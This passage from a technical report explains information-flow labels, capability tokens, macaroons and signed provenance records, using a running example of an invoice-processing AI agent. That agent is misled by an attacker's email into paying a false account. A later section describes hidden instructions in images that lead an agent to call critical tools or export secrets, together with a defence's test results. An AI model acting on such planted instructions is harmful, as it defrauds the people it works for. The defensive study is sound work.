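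Gates let programs offer services that need extra rights. A thread that calls a gate jumps to a fixed point in another program's code and can acquire the rights stored in the gate. HiStar uses gates for login. Each user has a login service that owns the user's categories and hands them over after checking the password. The password check runs under a category that only the calling program can lift, so a malicious login service could reveal only whether the password was correct.

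HiStar regularly writes a snapshot of the whole system to disk, and at start-up it restores everything from the latest snapshot, including running threads. A segment's label is part of the segment, so HiStar saves it with the data and has no separate step for saving labels. The rights to lift labels also survive, because HiStar restores the threads and gates that own them. Two programs on the same machine can therefore share data through a file on disk with no more risk than through shared memory.

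Under this design, restarting the machine no longer gets rid of a program that has gone wrong, because the program comes back too. The 2006 version also lacked system-wide backup and restore, so it had no way to preserve labels if the disk failed.

### Flume: labels on Linux

To use Asbestos or HiStar, a company would have to replace its operating system. Flume, which Krohn, Yip and colleagues describe in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, adds labels to Linux instead. Its reference monitor runs as an ordinary program, and a small kernel module stops other programs from bypassing it.

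Flume calls its categories *tags*. Each process p has a set of secrecy tags, S_p, and a set of integrity tags, I_p. A secrecy tag means that the process may have seen data of that kind. An integrity tag means that everything it has read carries a particular endorsement. Labels therefore compare as follows:

(S₁, I₁) ⊑ (S₂, I₂) exactly when S₁ ⊆ S₂ and I₂ ⊆ I₁

A process that holds the permission t⁺ may add tag t to its own labels, and one that holds t⁻ may remove it. The process that creates a tag receives both permissions and can make one of them available to all processes. Krohn and colleagues call these permissions capabilities, but they are quite different from CaMeL's capability labels.

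| Kind of tag | Everybody holds | The creator keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| secrecy | t⁺ | t⁻ | anyone may read the data, but few may release it |
| integrity | t⁻ | t⁺ | anyone may give up the endorsement, but few may grant it |

If a process wants to change its secrecy or integrity label from L to L′, Flume checks the change against O_p, the set of permissions that the process holds:

{L′ − L}⁺ ∪ {L − L′}⁻ ⊆ O_p

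In words, the process needs t⁺ for every tag it adds and t⁻ for every tag it removes.

A process that holds both permissions for a tag could declassify data by accident every time it sent something. Flume prevents this with *endpoints*. Each open file, pipe or network connection has an endpoint with its own labels, which normally match those of the process. If D_p is the set of tags for which the process holds both permissions, it may write through an endpoint e only if

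(S_p − S_e) ∪ (I_e − I_p) ⊆ D_p

For writing, an endpoint may omit one of the process's secrecy tags, or add an integrity tag the process lacks, only if the process holds both permissions for that tag. For reading, the subtractions are reversed: (S_e − S_p) ∪ (I_p − I_e) ⊆ D_p. A program can declassify data on one connection while staying restricted on all others. Flume can also report an error when a program requests an unsafe endpoint, because the safety check depends only on the program's own labels and permissions.

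Flume treats the network as a process with no tags. A program that holds a secret cannot send to the network unless it has permission to remove the secrecy tag. A program with an integrity tag cannot read from the network unless it has permission to endorse the data it receives.

*Unconfined* programs have empty labels and use Linux as usual. *Confined* programs cannot open files directly, so a modified C library sends their requests to the monitor, which checks the labels and opens the file for them. Krohn and colleagues ran the unmodified Apache web server and Python interpreter. Their version of the MoinMoin wiki still contained two known access-control bugs, but neither could reveal private pages.

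### How Flume saves labels and permissions

In Flume, a file's labels never change after the file is created. Flume stores them in extended attributes, as RESIN does, and represents long labels with short identifiers so that they fit. Some network file systems don't support extended attributes, so on those Flume stores the identifier in the fields that normally record the file's user and group.

A program can easily lose a file's extended attributes when copying it, but a confined program can't lose the file's restrictions this way. To read a secret file, a confined `cp` process must first take on the file's secrecy tags. Without permission to remove those tags, it can write only to files that also have them. The new file therefore has a suitable label even though `cp` has no code for handling labels.

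A file's name can also reveal a secret, so Flume doesn't let a process with a secret create files in a less secret directory. Instead, the process can create empty files before it reads the secret, or it can use a special directory whose name is a serialized copy of its labels.

A process loses its permissions when it exits. If nobody still held t⁻ for a secrecy tag, no program could release the files marked with it. Flume therefore has a *tag registry*, a trusted service with its own database. A process that holds a permission can ask for a *login token*, a long random string. Any process that later presents the token receives the permission, even after a restart or on another machine that uses the same registry.

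A login token must stay secret, since anyone who copies it gains its permission. Flume can store the token in a *setlabel* file with a program's command. No process may read the file, but a process with suitable labels may ask Flume to run the program, which then starts with the permission. A company could use this to start Bob's approval program each morning without giving the program's permission to anything else.

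### Speed and trusted code

The measurements below compare each system with a conventional one on similar hardware. The Apache figure is for a setup that starts a new program for every request and does not isolate users from each other.

| System | Task | Conventional system | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | answer a web request, with 1,000 sessions in memory (median) | 3.37 ms (Apache) | 3.41 ms |
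| HiStar | compile the HiStar kernel | 4.7 s (Linux) | 6.2 s |
| HiStar | start and finish a tiny program | 0.18 ms (Linux) | 1.35 ms |
| HiStar | scan a 100 MB file for viruses | 18.7 s (Linux) | 18.7 s |
| Flume | open an existing file | 3.2 µs (Linux) | 110.3 µs |
| Flume | show a wiki page | 117 ms (MoinMoin) | 156 ms |

Asbestos slows down as labels grow. With 10,000 sessions, some trusted processes had more than 20,000 categories in their labels, and the Asbestos web server handled about half as many requests per second as the Apache setup it was compared with. Password lookups also contributed to the slowdown.

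HiStar is slow at starting programs because its Unix library makes 317 system calls where Linux makes nine. It is also slow when a program must save each directory change immediately, because HiStar then saves the state of the whole system. Deleting 10,000 small files this way took 456 seconds, compared with 173 on Linux. Most GNU software runs on HiStar unmodified, according to the 2011 article.

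Flume adds between 35 and 286 microseconds to most system calls it handles. One wiki page needed 753 such calls, mainly because Python searches many places for its modules. The wiki served 43% fewer pages per second when users were reading and 34% fewer when they were editing. The delay would matter most to a program that opens thousands of small files.

HiStar's kernel has 15,200 lines of C. Zeldovich and colleagues say this is roughly 45% fewer than the Asbestos kernel, which implies about 28,000 lines for Asbestos. Flume adds 21,500 lines of trusted code but also relies on the entire Linux kernel. An attacker who gains administrator rights on a Flume machine can read and change the underlying files directly. HiStar has no all-powerful administrator account. Its administrators can delete any user's data to free space but have no special right to read it.

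### The vendor table under Flume's rules

Suppose the company keeps its supplier records in files on a Flume machine. It creates a secrecy tag f for financial data. Any program may add f, but only programs run by Alice or Bob and a small bank connector may remove it. The company also creates an integrity tag v for verified accounts. Any program may remove v, but only Bob's approval program and the bank connector hold v⁺, the capability to add it.

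| Process or file | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| agent that read Acme's email | {f} | {} |
| file of new suppliers | {f} | {} |
| file of verified suppliers | {f} | {v} |
| payment program | {f} | {v} |
| bank connector | {f} | {v} |

The agent writes Acme's account number to the file of new suppliers. It cannot write to the verified file, because it lacks the tag v. The next morning, the payment program tries to open the file of new suppliers. Flume blocks it, because the program has v and the file doesn't.

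The payment program could request an endpoint without v, which would let it read unverified data while keeping its own label. To do this, the program would need both permissions for v. It lacks v⁺, so Flume rejects this request too.

The payment program's only other option is to drop v and so take on the file's label. Flume normally allows this because the label-change rule requires v⁻, which every process holds. The program can then read Acme's number, but it can no longer pay, because the bank connector accepts instructions only through an endpoint that requires v, and the program cannot add v again.

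If the payment program has a verified payment log open for writing, it can't drop v. Flume treats an open file as open until the process exits, so the log's endpoint would still carry an endorsement that the process no longer has.

None of this depends on the payment program's code, so a program written without labels in mind that opens the file and reads it gets the same refusal. For processes without special permissions, the round-trip condition holds for the same reason as in IFDB.

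After Bob confirms the number by phone, his approval program can read it from the new file and copy it to the verified one. The program holds both permissions for v, so it can read unverified data through a suitable endpoint without losing v. Because file labels never change, endorsing data always means copying it to another file. This also prevents the earlier problem in which an attacker's number inherited the old number's "trusted" mark.

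The company needs two files, because a single file would keep Acme out if it carried v and stop the whole payment run if it didn't. Moving the data into an ordinary database would not help, because the database server is one process that handles every row. The server would either lose v or need v⁺, and holding v⁺ would make it part of the trusted computing base.

### Which conditions a shared kernel meets

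A shared kernel is most useful for preventing readers from ignoring labels. It also labels every file and message a confined program produces, including exports and backups the programmer forgot about. File names, error codes and timing can still carry information, and the three systems close only some of these channels.

Labels are hard to forge because programs cannot write to where the kernel or monitor keeps them. This protection ends if someone removes the disk and edits it on another machine, or when data goes out over the network, since the receiving machine gets the bytes without their labels. DStar, a later system, extends HiStar's labels to other machines.

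The kernel ensures that all programs compare labels in the same way, but it can't check that they use a category to mean the same thing. If one team adds v after phoning a supplier and another adds it after checking that the number has the right length, the kernel treats both as equally trustworthy. A program that converts an interpreter's label, such as (untrusted, {Alice, Bob}), into Flume's tags must also do so correctly.

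The kernel also labels whole files and processes, not individual values. It can detect that a program opens a file, but not which variables the program combines afterwards, so it has to assume that everything a process has read may affect everything it writes. If an agent reads a verified contract and then Acme's email, CaMeL's interpreter can still treat a payment limit from the contract as trusted. Under Flume, the agent must drop v before reading the email, and every file it writes from then on is unverified.

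An interpreter could keep its finer labels by holding v⁺ and writing trusted and untrusted values to separate files. The company would then have to trust the interpreter to sort the values correctly, but it still wouldn't have to trust the programs that read the files. With HiStar, the company could also divide the agent into several threads with different labels.

These coarse labels matter less for the language model, because its output usually gets a single label anyway. *ActPlane* (2026), a system for controlling AI agents, follows Flume and HiStar in labelling processes, files and network endpoints. Its labels accumulate unless someone deliberately removes them, so label creep is likely in a long-running agent.

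## Passing labels and permissions between machines

Two machines do not share a kernel. Suppose the agent that reads Acme's email runs on machine A and the payment program runs on machine B. A's kernel may have labelled the account number, but the label uses A's category names, which are not defined on B. Even if B could interpret the label, it could not safely rely on it, because an attacker might control A.

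Flume's tag registry can serve several machines, but all of them have to be trustworthy. *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control*, by Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, describes DStar, which needs no registry and no machine that all the others trust. DStar connects machines that run HiStar, Flume or ordinary Linux. Linux doesn't enforce the labels, so all the software on a Linux machine has to behave correctly.

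### An exporter on each machine

Each machine runs an *exporter*, the only program that sends and receives DStar messages over the network. A DStar label is a set of secrecy and integrity categories, and DStar compares labels the same way Flume does.

Neither machine can check the labels of both programs at once, so every message has a label of its own. If program S sends message M to program R, DStar enforces

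L_S ⊑ L_M ⊑ L_R

A's kernel checks the left half and B's kernel checks the right half. A program that owns a category may ignore that category in its own half. If neither program ignores a category, and both machines behave correctly, the round-trip condition ℓ ⊑ ℓ′ follows by transitivity.

The exporters also need category names that work on every machine. Each exporter signs with a private key, and anyone can check its signatures with its public key. A category's name consists of its creator's public key, its type (secrecy or integrity) and an identification number. Two exporters can't choose the same name by accident, because their keys differ.

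At first, only the exporter that created a category may handle it. The creator can extend this right to another exporter by signing a *delegation certificate*, which contains the category's name, the other exporter's public key and an expiry date. The second exporter can then sign a certificate for a third, as long as the whole chain of certificates back to the creator accompanies the new one.

Zeldovich and colleagues call these names *self-certifying*, because each name contains the key needed to check the chain. An exporter can therefore check the chain without contacting another machine. This prevents a leak, since a network query could reveal that a program is handling a secret. But an administrator still has to enter the first keys by hand.

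### Sending the account number from A to B

Suppose the company creates its categories f (financial data) and v (verified accounts) on machine B. B's exporter signs a certificate that lets A handle f for a week, but it signs none for v. The agent on A then sends Acme's account number to B:

1. The agent gives the message to A's exporter, labelled with A's local version of f. A's kernel checks that the agent's label may flow to the message's label.
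2. A's exporter translates the local category into the global name f.
3. Before sending anything, A's exporter checks that B may handle every secrecy category on the message. B created f, so the check passes.
4. B's exporter checks that A may handle every integrity category on the message. The message has none, so this check passes too.
5. B's exporter translates f into B's local version, and B's kernel delivers the message only to a program whose label can accept it.

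The payment program has v in its label and the message doesn't, so B's kernel blocks the delivery. If an attacker takes over A and adds v to the message, step 4 fails because A has no certificate for v. If the agent tries to send the number to an outside machine, step 3 fails and nothing leaves A.

Let T_A and T_B be the sets of categories that the two exporters may handle. For a message with secrecy categories S_M and integrity categories I_M, sent over the public internet, steps 3 and 4 amount to

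S_M ⊆ T_B and I_M ⊆ T_A

The translation also needs protection, because an attacker who could change it might cause B's exporter to label an incoming secret with a local category that the attacker owns. On HiStar, the exporter therefore records each translation in kernel objects that only the exporter can create or modify. Like Asbestos, DStar doesn't report to a sender whether its message arrived, but programs that are allowed to communicate in both directions can add their own acknowledgements.

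### A web server on several machines

Zeldovich and colleagues tested DStar with a web server that turns a user's text file into a two-page PDF. A front-end server handled browser connections, an application server ran the untrusted PDF software, and a data server stored the files and checked passwords. After a user logged in, the data server issued a certificate that let the front-end server handle that user's categories for a few minutes. The front-end server then delegated those categories to the application server.

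For comparison, the team also ran a trivial program that returned the text file unchanged.

| Set-up | PDFs per second | Time for one PDF | Text files per second | Time for one text file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache on Linux, one machine | 7.6 | 137 ms | 110.3 | 15.7 ms |
| HiStar, one machine | 6.3 | 161 ms | 37.8 | 30.8 ms |
| DStar, all parts on one machine | 5.2 | 194 ms | 17.0 | 63.0 ms |
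| DStar, separate machines | depends on their number | 511 ms | depends on their number | 345 ms |

Spreading the work over several machines added about a third of a second per request, which is tolerable for slow tasks but not for trivial ones. Adding machines raised the number of PDFs per second.

Signing a certificate took 1.37 milliseconds, and checking one took 0.012 milliseconds. A message with one category, one certificate and one translation took up 1,348 bytes, excluding its content. That is nearly a hundred times the length of Acme's account number. Compression would roughly halve that size.

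A company could also keep its Linux servers and send only untrusted code to a HiStar machine. A minimal script took 15.7 milliseconds this way, compared with 6.3 on a second Linux machine.

### What a compromised machine exposes

An attacker who controls the application server can read and alter the data of users whose requests the server is handling or has recently handled. Other users' data stays safe because the data server's exporter won't send it without a certificate. The attacker can't renew an old certificate, since every chain includes a short-lived certificate from the data server. This protection depends on the data server's clock and doesn't extend to data the attacker has already copied.

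A front-end server is more valuable to an attacker because it receives passwords. Someone who steals a password there can log in again after the certificates expire. The server also holds the private key for the site's encrypted connections, which would help an attacker impersonate the site.

A compromised data server exposes all its own users, because its exporter created their categories. It does not expose users on other data servers, so several companies could use one payroll website while each kept its employees' records on its own machine.

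In the Acme example, an attacker who controls A can disclose any financial data that reaches A, but can't mark an account number as verified, because the company delegates f and v separately. Even without controlling a machine, an attacker on the network can observe which machines exchange encrypted messages, and a malicious program could use that traffic as a signal.

### Why permissions need different protection

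A DStar message can also give the recipient ownership of a category, and with it permission to declassify or endorse data. Permissions and labels are vulnerable to different kinds of damage because a permission lets its holder act, while a label restricts data wherever the data goes.

| If somebody... | Label | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| removes it | the data may spread without restriction | the holder can no longer act |
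| copies it | no harm, unless they attach the copy to other data | they can act too |
| changes it | untrusted data may pass as trusted | they may be able to do more than the issuer allowed |

A label has to stay attached to its value but usually doesn't have to be secret. A stranger must not obtain a usable copy of a permission, though a permission can be lost without creating a security problem.

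Inside one program, a permission can be an ordinary reference to an object, provided that the language stops code from inventing references. The reference is useless on another machine or after a restart. Miller, in *Robust Composition*, describes how the programming language E turns it into a string that a program can store. The string begins with `captp://` and has three parts:

- a *VatID*, which identifies the public key of the *vat*, the process that hosts the object;
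- a search path, which helps other programs find the vat on the network;
- a *Swiss number*, which identifies the object and is too long to guess.

A program that has the string looks for the vat and checks that the vat has the right public key and the matching private key. It then sets up an encrypted connection before revealing the Swiss number. The VatID protects the program from an impostor vat, and the Swiss number prevents strangers from using the object. As with DStar's first keys, somebody has to deliver the first string safely by other means, such as a phone call.

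E also has an object form of the stored reference, called a *SturdyRef*. If the network fails or a vat crashes, live references between machines break permanently, and programs use stored references to get new ones. The creator of a stored reference can give it an expiry date, make it cancellable or let it end when the vat crashes. Cap'n Proto, a system for calling objects on other machines, similarly has a `save()` method that produces a SturdyRef.

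Programs may also need to save objects that hold permissions. If a malicious object could write anything into its own saved form, it could add a permission for the bank's payment service and gain that permission when restored. Goblins, a programming library from the Spritely Institute, prevents this by letting an object describe itself using only the permissions it already has. Lemmer-Webber credits Miller's paper *Safe Serialization Under Mutual Suspicion* with most of the key ideas behind this design.

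An intruder who breaks into a server that stores Swiss numbers can use every number they find, as Lemmer Webber (2019) points out in *non-bearer/swissNum sturdyrefs*. The owner can cancel them all, but this also cuts off the honest holders. Lemmer Webber proposes giving each reference its own key pair, so that the server stores only public keys and the holder signs a fresh random challenge at each use. In a reply, Neil Madden suggests the simpler fix of storing only a hash of each Swiss number, from which nobody can recover the number. Neither fix protects the server's own references to other machines.

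### Macaroons: tokens that holders can narrow

A Swiss number gives access to everything its object can do. If Bob wants the agent to make only small payments, someone has to create a second object that enforces the limit. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that any holder can restrict without contacting the service that issued it.

The design relies on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Without the key, nobody can compute the code for a new message, and nobody can work back from a code to the key. Suppose the company's payment service has a secret root key K. It gives Bob a token with an identifier and this signature:

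s₀ = HMAC(K, "TEST-TOKEN-01")

Bob wants the agent to pay up to 500 euros, until Friday. He adds two restrictions, called *caveats*, using each signature as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount <= 500 EUR")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time <= 2026-12-11 23:59")

The agent receives the identifier, both caveats and only the last signature:

```
identifier   TEST-TOKEN-01
caveat       amount <= 500 EUR
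caveat       time <= 2026-12-11 23:59
signature    s₂
```

The agent can't remove the Friday limit, because it would need s₁, which it can't compute from s₂. It can add "amount <= 50 EUR" before giving the token to another program. Adding "amount <= 5000 EUR" would have no effect, because every caveat has to hold. When a request arrives, the payment service recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with the token's signature and checks each caveat against the request.

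This suits agents that pass work to other agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that permissions must narrow at each step as work passes from agent to agent. They find that OAuth 2.0, a widely used authorisation standard, handles one step well but has no method for chaining several.

Macaroons are also fast. Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC, compared with 458 for an RSA public-key signature. Checking a macaroon with four caveats added about half a millisecond to a web request. However, only the issuing service can check a macaroon, because anyone with the root key could also forge one. Madden (2024), in *Macaroons*, lists the lack of a standard as another reason not to use them. Each service decides what its caveats mean, so two services could interpret "amount" differently.

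Bob can also add a caveat that only another service can satisfy, such as one that requires confirmation from his approval service. His software chooses a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat, one for the approval service and one for the payment service. If the approval service agrees, it uses the key to issue a second macaroon, called a *discharge*, which can have its own caveats. The agent combines the signatures of the two macaroons so that a dishonest recipient can't reuse the discharge with a different token, then sends both macaroons with its request.

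Birgisson and colleagues call macaroons credentials, not capabilities, because holding a macaroon doesn't grant access if its caveats fail. In *Comparing capability systems*, Karp (2026) nevertheless counts them as a type of capability system.

### Stolen, replayed and revoked tokens

A thief who copies the agent's token can pay any account up to 500 euros per request until Friday, so 20 requests could cost the company 10,000 euros. To cap the overall amount, the payment service would have to keep its own running total. Bob could add a caveat that limits requests to the agent's network address, or one that requires a signature made with the agent's private key. Neither caveat would help if the thief controls the agent's machine.

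An attacker can replay a request without changing its token. Suppose an attacker records the request "pay Acme 480 euros" and sends it again. The token is still valid and the amount is still below the limit, so the company pays twice. The agent could also cause a double payment by retrying after a lost reply. The payment service can prevent both by giving each payment a number and accepting that number only once.

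Revocation depends on what the service stores. If it keeps K in a database, deleting K cancels the agent's token, along with Bob's original and every other token made from it. To cancel only the agent's token, the service can keep a list of cancelled signatures. The agent could change its last signature by adding a harmless caveat, so the service has to check every signature in the chain against the list.

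A third option is a caveat that requires a recent discharge from a revocation service. If each discharge lasts one minute, Bob can stop payments within about a minute. But payments also stop whenever the service is down.

### A valid token with an attacker's account number

None of these measures stops the confused-deputy attack on Acme's invoice. The agent asks the payment service to send 480 euros to the false account number from the email. The signature is correct, the amount is below 500 and the deadline has not passed, so the payment goes through. The attacker gains what Miller calls *authority*, the ability to cause an effect either directly or through other programs.

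Proving the agent's identity doesn't help either. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a credential identifying a running program "authenticates the container and not the content".

Bob could add a caveat that names Acme's account. The token would then identify the account and authorise the payment, as in Hardy's remedy. This works if Bob takes the account number from a reliable source, but he needs a separate token for each supplier. If the agent adds the caveat after reading the email, the token will name the attacker's account.

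A more flexible solution is for the approval service to issue a discharge with the caveat "pay only this account" after someone has confirmed a supplier's number by phone. The payment service then rejects requests to pay any other account, even if the agent's token is valid.

With DStar, the payment service could require both a valid token and the integrity category v on the payment instruction. The token would limit how much the agent can pay and for how long, while v would show that the account number had passed through Bob's approval program. The service would then reject a payment to an unverified account number even if the agent had a valid token.

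## Signed records of where data came from

DStar protects a label while a message travels, but the receiving program may then save the account number in an ordinary database, where anyone who can edit the row can also edit its label. A digital signature, like those on DStar's certificates, makes such edits detectable, so the company no longer has to rely on the database to keep the label intact.

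### Signing and checking the vendor row

When the agent saves Acme's account number, it can write a provenance record beside it:

```
{
  "field":   "vendors / Acme Supplies / account",
  "hash":    "<SHA-256 of TEST-0000-4417>",
  "label":   {"integrity": "untrusted", "readers": ["Alice", "Bob"]},
  "author":  "invoice-agent",
  "parents": ["<SHA-256 of the email's record>"],
  "version": 7
}
```

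SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same code, so the `hash` entry ties the record to one exact account number, and the `parents` entry ties it to the record of the email that the number came from. The agent turns the whole record into bytes by a fixed rule, called a canonical encoding, and signs them.

The next morning, the payment program goes through these steps:

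1. It checks the signature with the agent's public key, which an administrator installed beforehand.
2. It hashes the account number in the row and compares the result with the record.
3. It checks that the record names this row and column and has the current version number.
4. It fetches each parent record and checks that too.
5. It checks that the author had the right to assign this label.
6. It applies its payment policy, which rejects the number as untrusted.

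For step 5, suppose the record has label ℓ and its parents have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. The program requires

ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊑ ℓ

unless the author has permission to endorse or declassify, as Bob's approval program does. If every record in the chain passes this test and lists all its parents, then without such exceptions the round-trip condition holds all the way from the email to the payment.

The record has to name the row because a hash identifies only the content. Suppose Bob has verified an account for another supplier, Birch Ltd. Without the `field` entry, someone with write access could copy Birch's account number and its record into Acme's row. Every check would pass, and Acme's money would go to Birch.

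Hashes can also reveal short values. The account number above has eight digits, so a laptop can hash all 100 million possibilities in about a minute and see which one matches. Either the record must get the same protection from outsiders as the number itself, or the agent must add a secret random string to the number before hashing it.

At the speeds measured for DStar, signing all 300 fields of the vendor table separately would take only about 0.4 seconds, and checking the signatures would take about 4 milliseconds.

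### Ambiguous encodings, old records and missing parents

Suppose a simpler record lists readers and sources by name, and the agent signs them as one comma-separated line:

```
Alice,Bob,billing@acme.example
```

The agent means that Alice and Bob may read the value and that it came from the billing address. An attacker can present the same line, with the same valid signature, as a list of three readers and no outside sources. The value then looks trusted, and the attacker may receive it.

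One solution is to state the length of each part. In-toto, a system for protecting software builds, has adopted a signing format called DSSE. Sigstore's *package dsse* gives the bytes that the author signs, where SP is a space and LEN is a length:

"DSSEv1" + SP + LEN(type) + SP + type + SP + LEN(payload) + SP + payload

The reader uses the type to interpret the payload. The signature covers both, so nobody can pass off one kind of record as another. The reader checks the signature against the bytes exactly as they arrived, before parsing them, and never has to rebuild the encoding. Google Summer of Code's *in-toto* gives security as the reason for dropping the older method, which required a canonical form.

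A payload signed with DSSE can still be ambiguous. If a JSON record contains two `integrity` entries, some parsers keep the first and others the last, so two programs can get different labels from the same signed bytes. Programs should reject such records.

An old record, like a restored backup, can bring back an approval that Bob has since withdrawn. An attacker who kept a copy of the old row can put back the number, the record and the signature, all of them genuine. An expiry date limits how long this works. A version number stops it only if the payment program can get the current version from somewhere the attacker cannot edit.

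A record can also omit a parent. Suppose the agent combines a trusted contract with Acme's email to make a payment instruction. If the instruction's record lists both parents but the email's record has disappeared, the payment program finds a hash that matches no record and can refuse to pay. If the agent never listed the email, the chain looks complete and leads to the trusted contract, so the program can't tell from the chain that the email was used.

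### What a valid signature establishes

If all the hashes and signatures match when the payment program checks them, then someone with the agent's private key signed this record, and neither the record nor the account number has changed since.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the label is correct. If the interpreter computed the wrong label, as in the CaMeL program that leaked a secret through an untaken branch, the agent signs the wrong label and every later check accepts it. An attacker who controls the agent can sign any label that the agent's key allows. Similarly, the agent's signature on the email's record shows only that the agent received a message with Acme's address on it. To rely on the label, a reader must either trust the signer's software or require a proof of the computation, as in proof-carrying data.

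A signature also cannot make a recipient obey the label. This may matter less for integrity, because a company whose payment program ignores an "untrusted" label risks its own money and so has a reason to check. A list of permitted readers, however, protects other people from whoever holds the data. A dishonest recipient can verify that only Alice and Bob may read the number and then publish it anyway. Signed records therefore suit integrity better than confidentiality, which still needs encryption or a reference monitor.

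### Software builds: in-toto and SLSA

Many parties handle software before a user installs it, and signing each piece is not enough. *in-toto security self-assessment* (Torres-Arias and Cappos, 2019) describes a break-in at the website of Linux Mint, an operating system. The attackers sent visitors to a modified disk image in which every package was still signed. The image did not match its published checksum, but too few people checked, and within hours the attackers had a network of about a hundred hijacked machines.

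In-toto checks the whole chain. A project owner signs a *layout*, which lists the required steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and rules for how files pass between them. Whoever carries out a step signs a record with the command and the hashes of all the files that went in and came out. Before installation, the user's software checks that:

- the right owner signed the layout, and it has not expired;
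- every step has a record signed with an authorised key;
- the files match the layout's rules from step to step;
- any extra inspections in the layout succeed.

If one check fails, in-toto blocks the installation. The layout solves part of the missing-parent problem, because the user's software can check for each record the layout requires. A company could write a layout that requires a record from Bob's approval program for every verified account. Layouts are harder to write for agents, because agents plan different steps for each request. A CaMeL-style plan might serve as the layout, since the planner writes it before the agent reads any untrusted data.

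By default, in-toto accepts any file that the layout does not forbid, so its documentation recommends ending most lists of rules with `DISALLOW *`. Torres-Arias and Cappos note that an attacker can replay a complete set of slightly outdated records until the layout expires. The attacker can't mix records from different builds, because their hashes don't match. An attacker who steals the key for one step can forge only that step's records, but one who steals the owner's layout key can replace the whole layout. The owner can reduce both risks by requiring several keys, and should keep the layout key offline.

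SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) focuses on how a program was built and how well the build service was protected. Its provenance record uses in-toto's attestation format, whose stable version is 1.0, according to in-toto's *Specifications*. SLSA released version 1.2 of its specification in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025).

SLSA's *Build* guidance recommends checking a program by verifying the record's signature, comparing the program's hash with the one in the record, and confirming that the build service is on a list of trusted services. The verifier then compares the source repository and build settings with the values expected for that package. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a record applies to any file with the matching hash, whatever its name, so without this last comparison an attacker might offer one program, with its valid signed record, under another's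 name.

The record also lists the build's inputs, but even at its highest current level, SLSA requires only "best effort" completeness for files fetched during the build. The build service is responsible for filling in the record correctly, so an attacker who takes over the service can produce a false record with a valid signature.

SLSA rates a program independently of the components it includes, so a program can have the top level while containing a library with no provenance. With information-flow labels, by contrast, a program that joins labels produces output no more trusted than its least trusted input. Checking SLSA components recursively leads to label creep, because almost every program depends on something unrated, even if only the compiler that built its compiler, so verifiers need exceptions. A separate SLSA track for dependencies is still in development.

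A company could put its own labels in an SLSA record as extra fields, but other programs would ignore fields they do not recognise. The specification therefore advises that ignoring an extra field should never turn a refusal into an approval. An "untrusted" field breaks this rule, because a program that ignores it may accept the data. A "verified" field follows the rule if programs refuse data without it, as RESIN's interpreter refused unapproved code.

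### Photos and videos: C2PA

*Content Credentials* (January 2026) is version 2.3 of a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) for recording how people and programs make and edit media. A camera or editing program produces a signed *manifest* of statements about the file, such as how it was made. When someone edits the file, the editing program can add another manifest and keep the earlier ones as its history. C2PA recommends adding manifests only at significant moments, such as an export, because signing takes effort and long histories are harder to check. One manifest may therefore cover many small edits.

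A *hard binding*, which is a hash, ties the manifest to the file's exact content. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the decision to trust the manifest rests on the identity behind the signing key, which is not necessarily the photographer's. Slides from C2PA (2024) show that the organisation removed personal and organisational identity from its core standard and left it to a separate working group. Validation shows that the manifest's statements belong to the file, have the correct form and have not changed, but C2PA does not judge whether they are good or bad.

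Media files often lose their metadata or change format on the way to a viewer, which is much rarer for software packages. The schemes handle this differently:

| Event | in-toto | SLSA | C2PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| someone re-encodes the content | the hashes no longer match, and installation stops unless a recorded step explains the change | the hash no longer matches, so the old record does not apply | the hard binding fails, though a watermark or fingerprint may still help find the manifest |
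| someone removes the record | installation stops | the package registry or user decides whether to accept the program | the file looks like one that never had a manifest |

C2PA calls the watermark or fingerprint a *soft binding*. It survives moderate changes to a picture, so it can help a viewer find a lost manifest but cannot prove that the picture is unaltered. This fallback does not work for account numbers, because changing one digit gives a different account.

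C2PA has more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, but most pictures in circulation still have no manifest. A viewer who rejected every picture without one would reject most genuine photographs. The payment program can be stricter because one company controls its vendor table and can require a record for every row.

### Signing a label when a tool decodes content

An agent can also receive text that a tool has to extract from other data, such as words hidden in the logo of an email signature. A scanner that reads only the email's text misses them. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that labels such content when a tool decodes it. They built it into the software layer that handles an agent's tool calls under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools.

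The company registers its decoding tools, such as those that read text from images, and its critical tools, such as those that send email or make payments. When a tool returns a result, the layer creates a record containing the content, the tool's name, a trust label and the identifiers of the inputs. The label is "untrusted" if the tool is a registered decoder or any input was untrusted. The layer signs the record with an HMAC, the keyed code that macaroons also use, and gives the agent only the record's identifier.

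The layer also keeps a ledger that agents cannot edit. The ledger contains all the records and lists the untrusted content that has entered each agent's working context. Before a critical call, the layer looks up the call's arguments and traces everything they derive from. It blocks the call if a signature fails verification, a parent is missing, any source is untrusted, or the context contains untrusted content that nobody has approved.

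The last check covers influence that does not appear in the arguments. Suppose a hidden instruction leads an agent to try to export secrets, and the agent attaches a genuine "trusted" record from an unrelated configuration file. A program that checked only the signature would allow the export, but the layer blocks it because the ledger shows that the agent had read the hidden instruction.

Yocam and colleagues ran 24 attacks. All succeeded without a defence, and 15 succeeded against each of two text scanners. None succeeded against the new design or against a simpler tracker with unsigned labels. The team then switched off one part at a time to see what each contributed:

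| Part switched off | Hidden instruction causes a critical call | Agent attaches an unrelated trusted record | Forged "trusted" label reaches another machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| marking decoded content as untrusted | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| signatures | blocked | blocked | succeeds |
| ledger | blocked | succeeds | blocked |
| check before critical calls | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

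Creating and checking one signature took about 17 microseconds, or 0.16% of the time a typical tool call takes. Tracing the sources took longer as the chain grew, from about 10 microseconds for one record to 6.6 milliseconds for a thousand.
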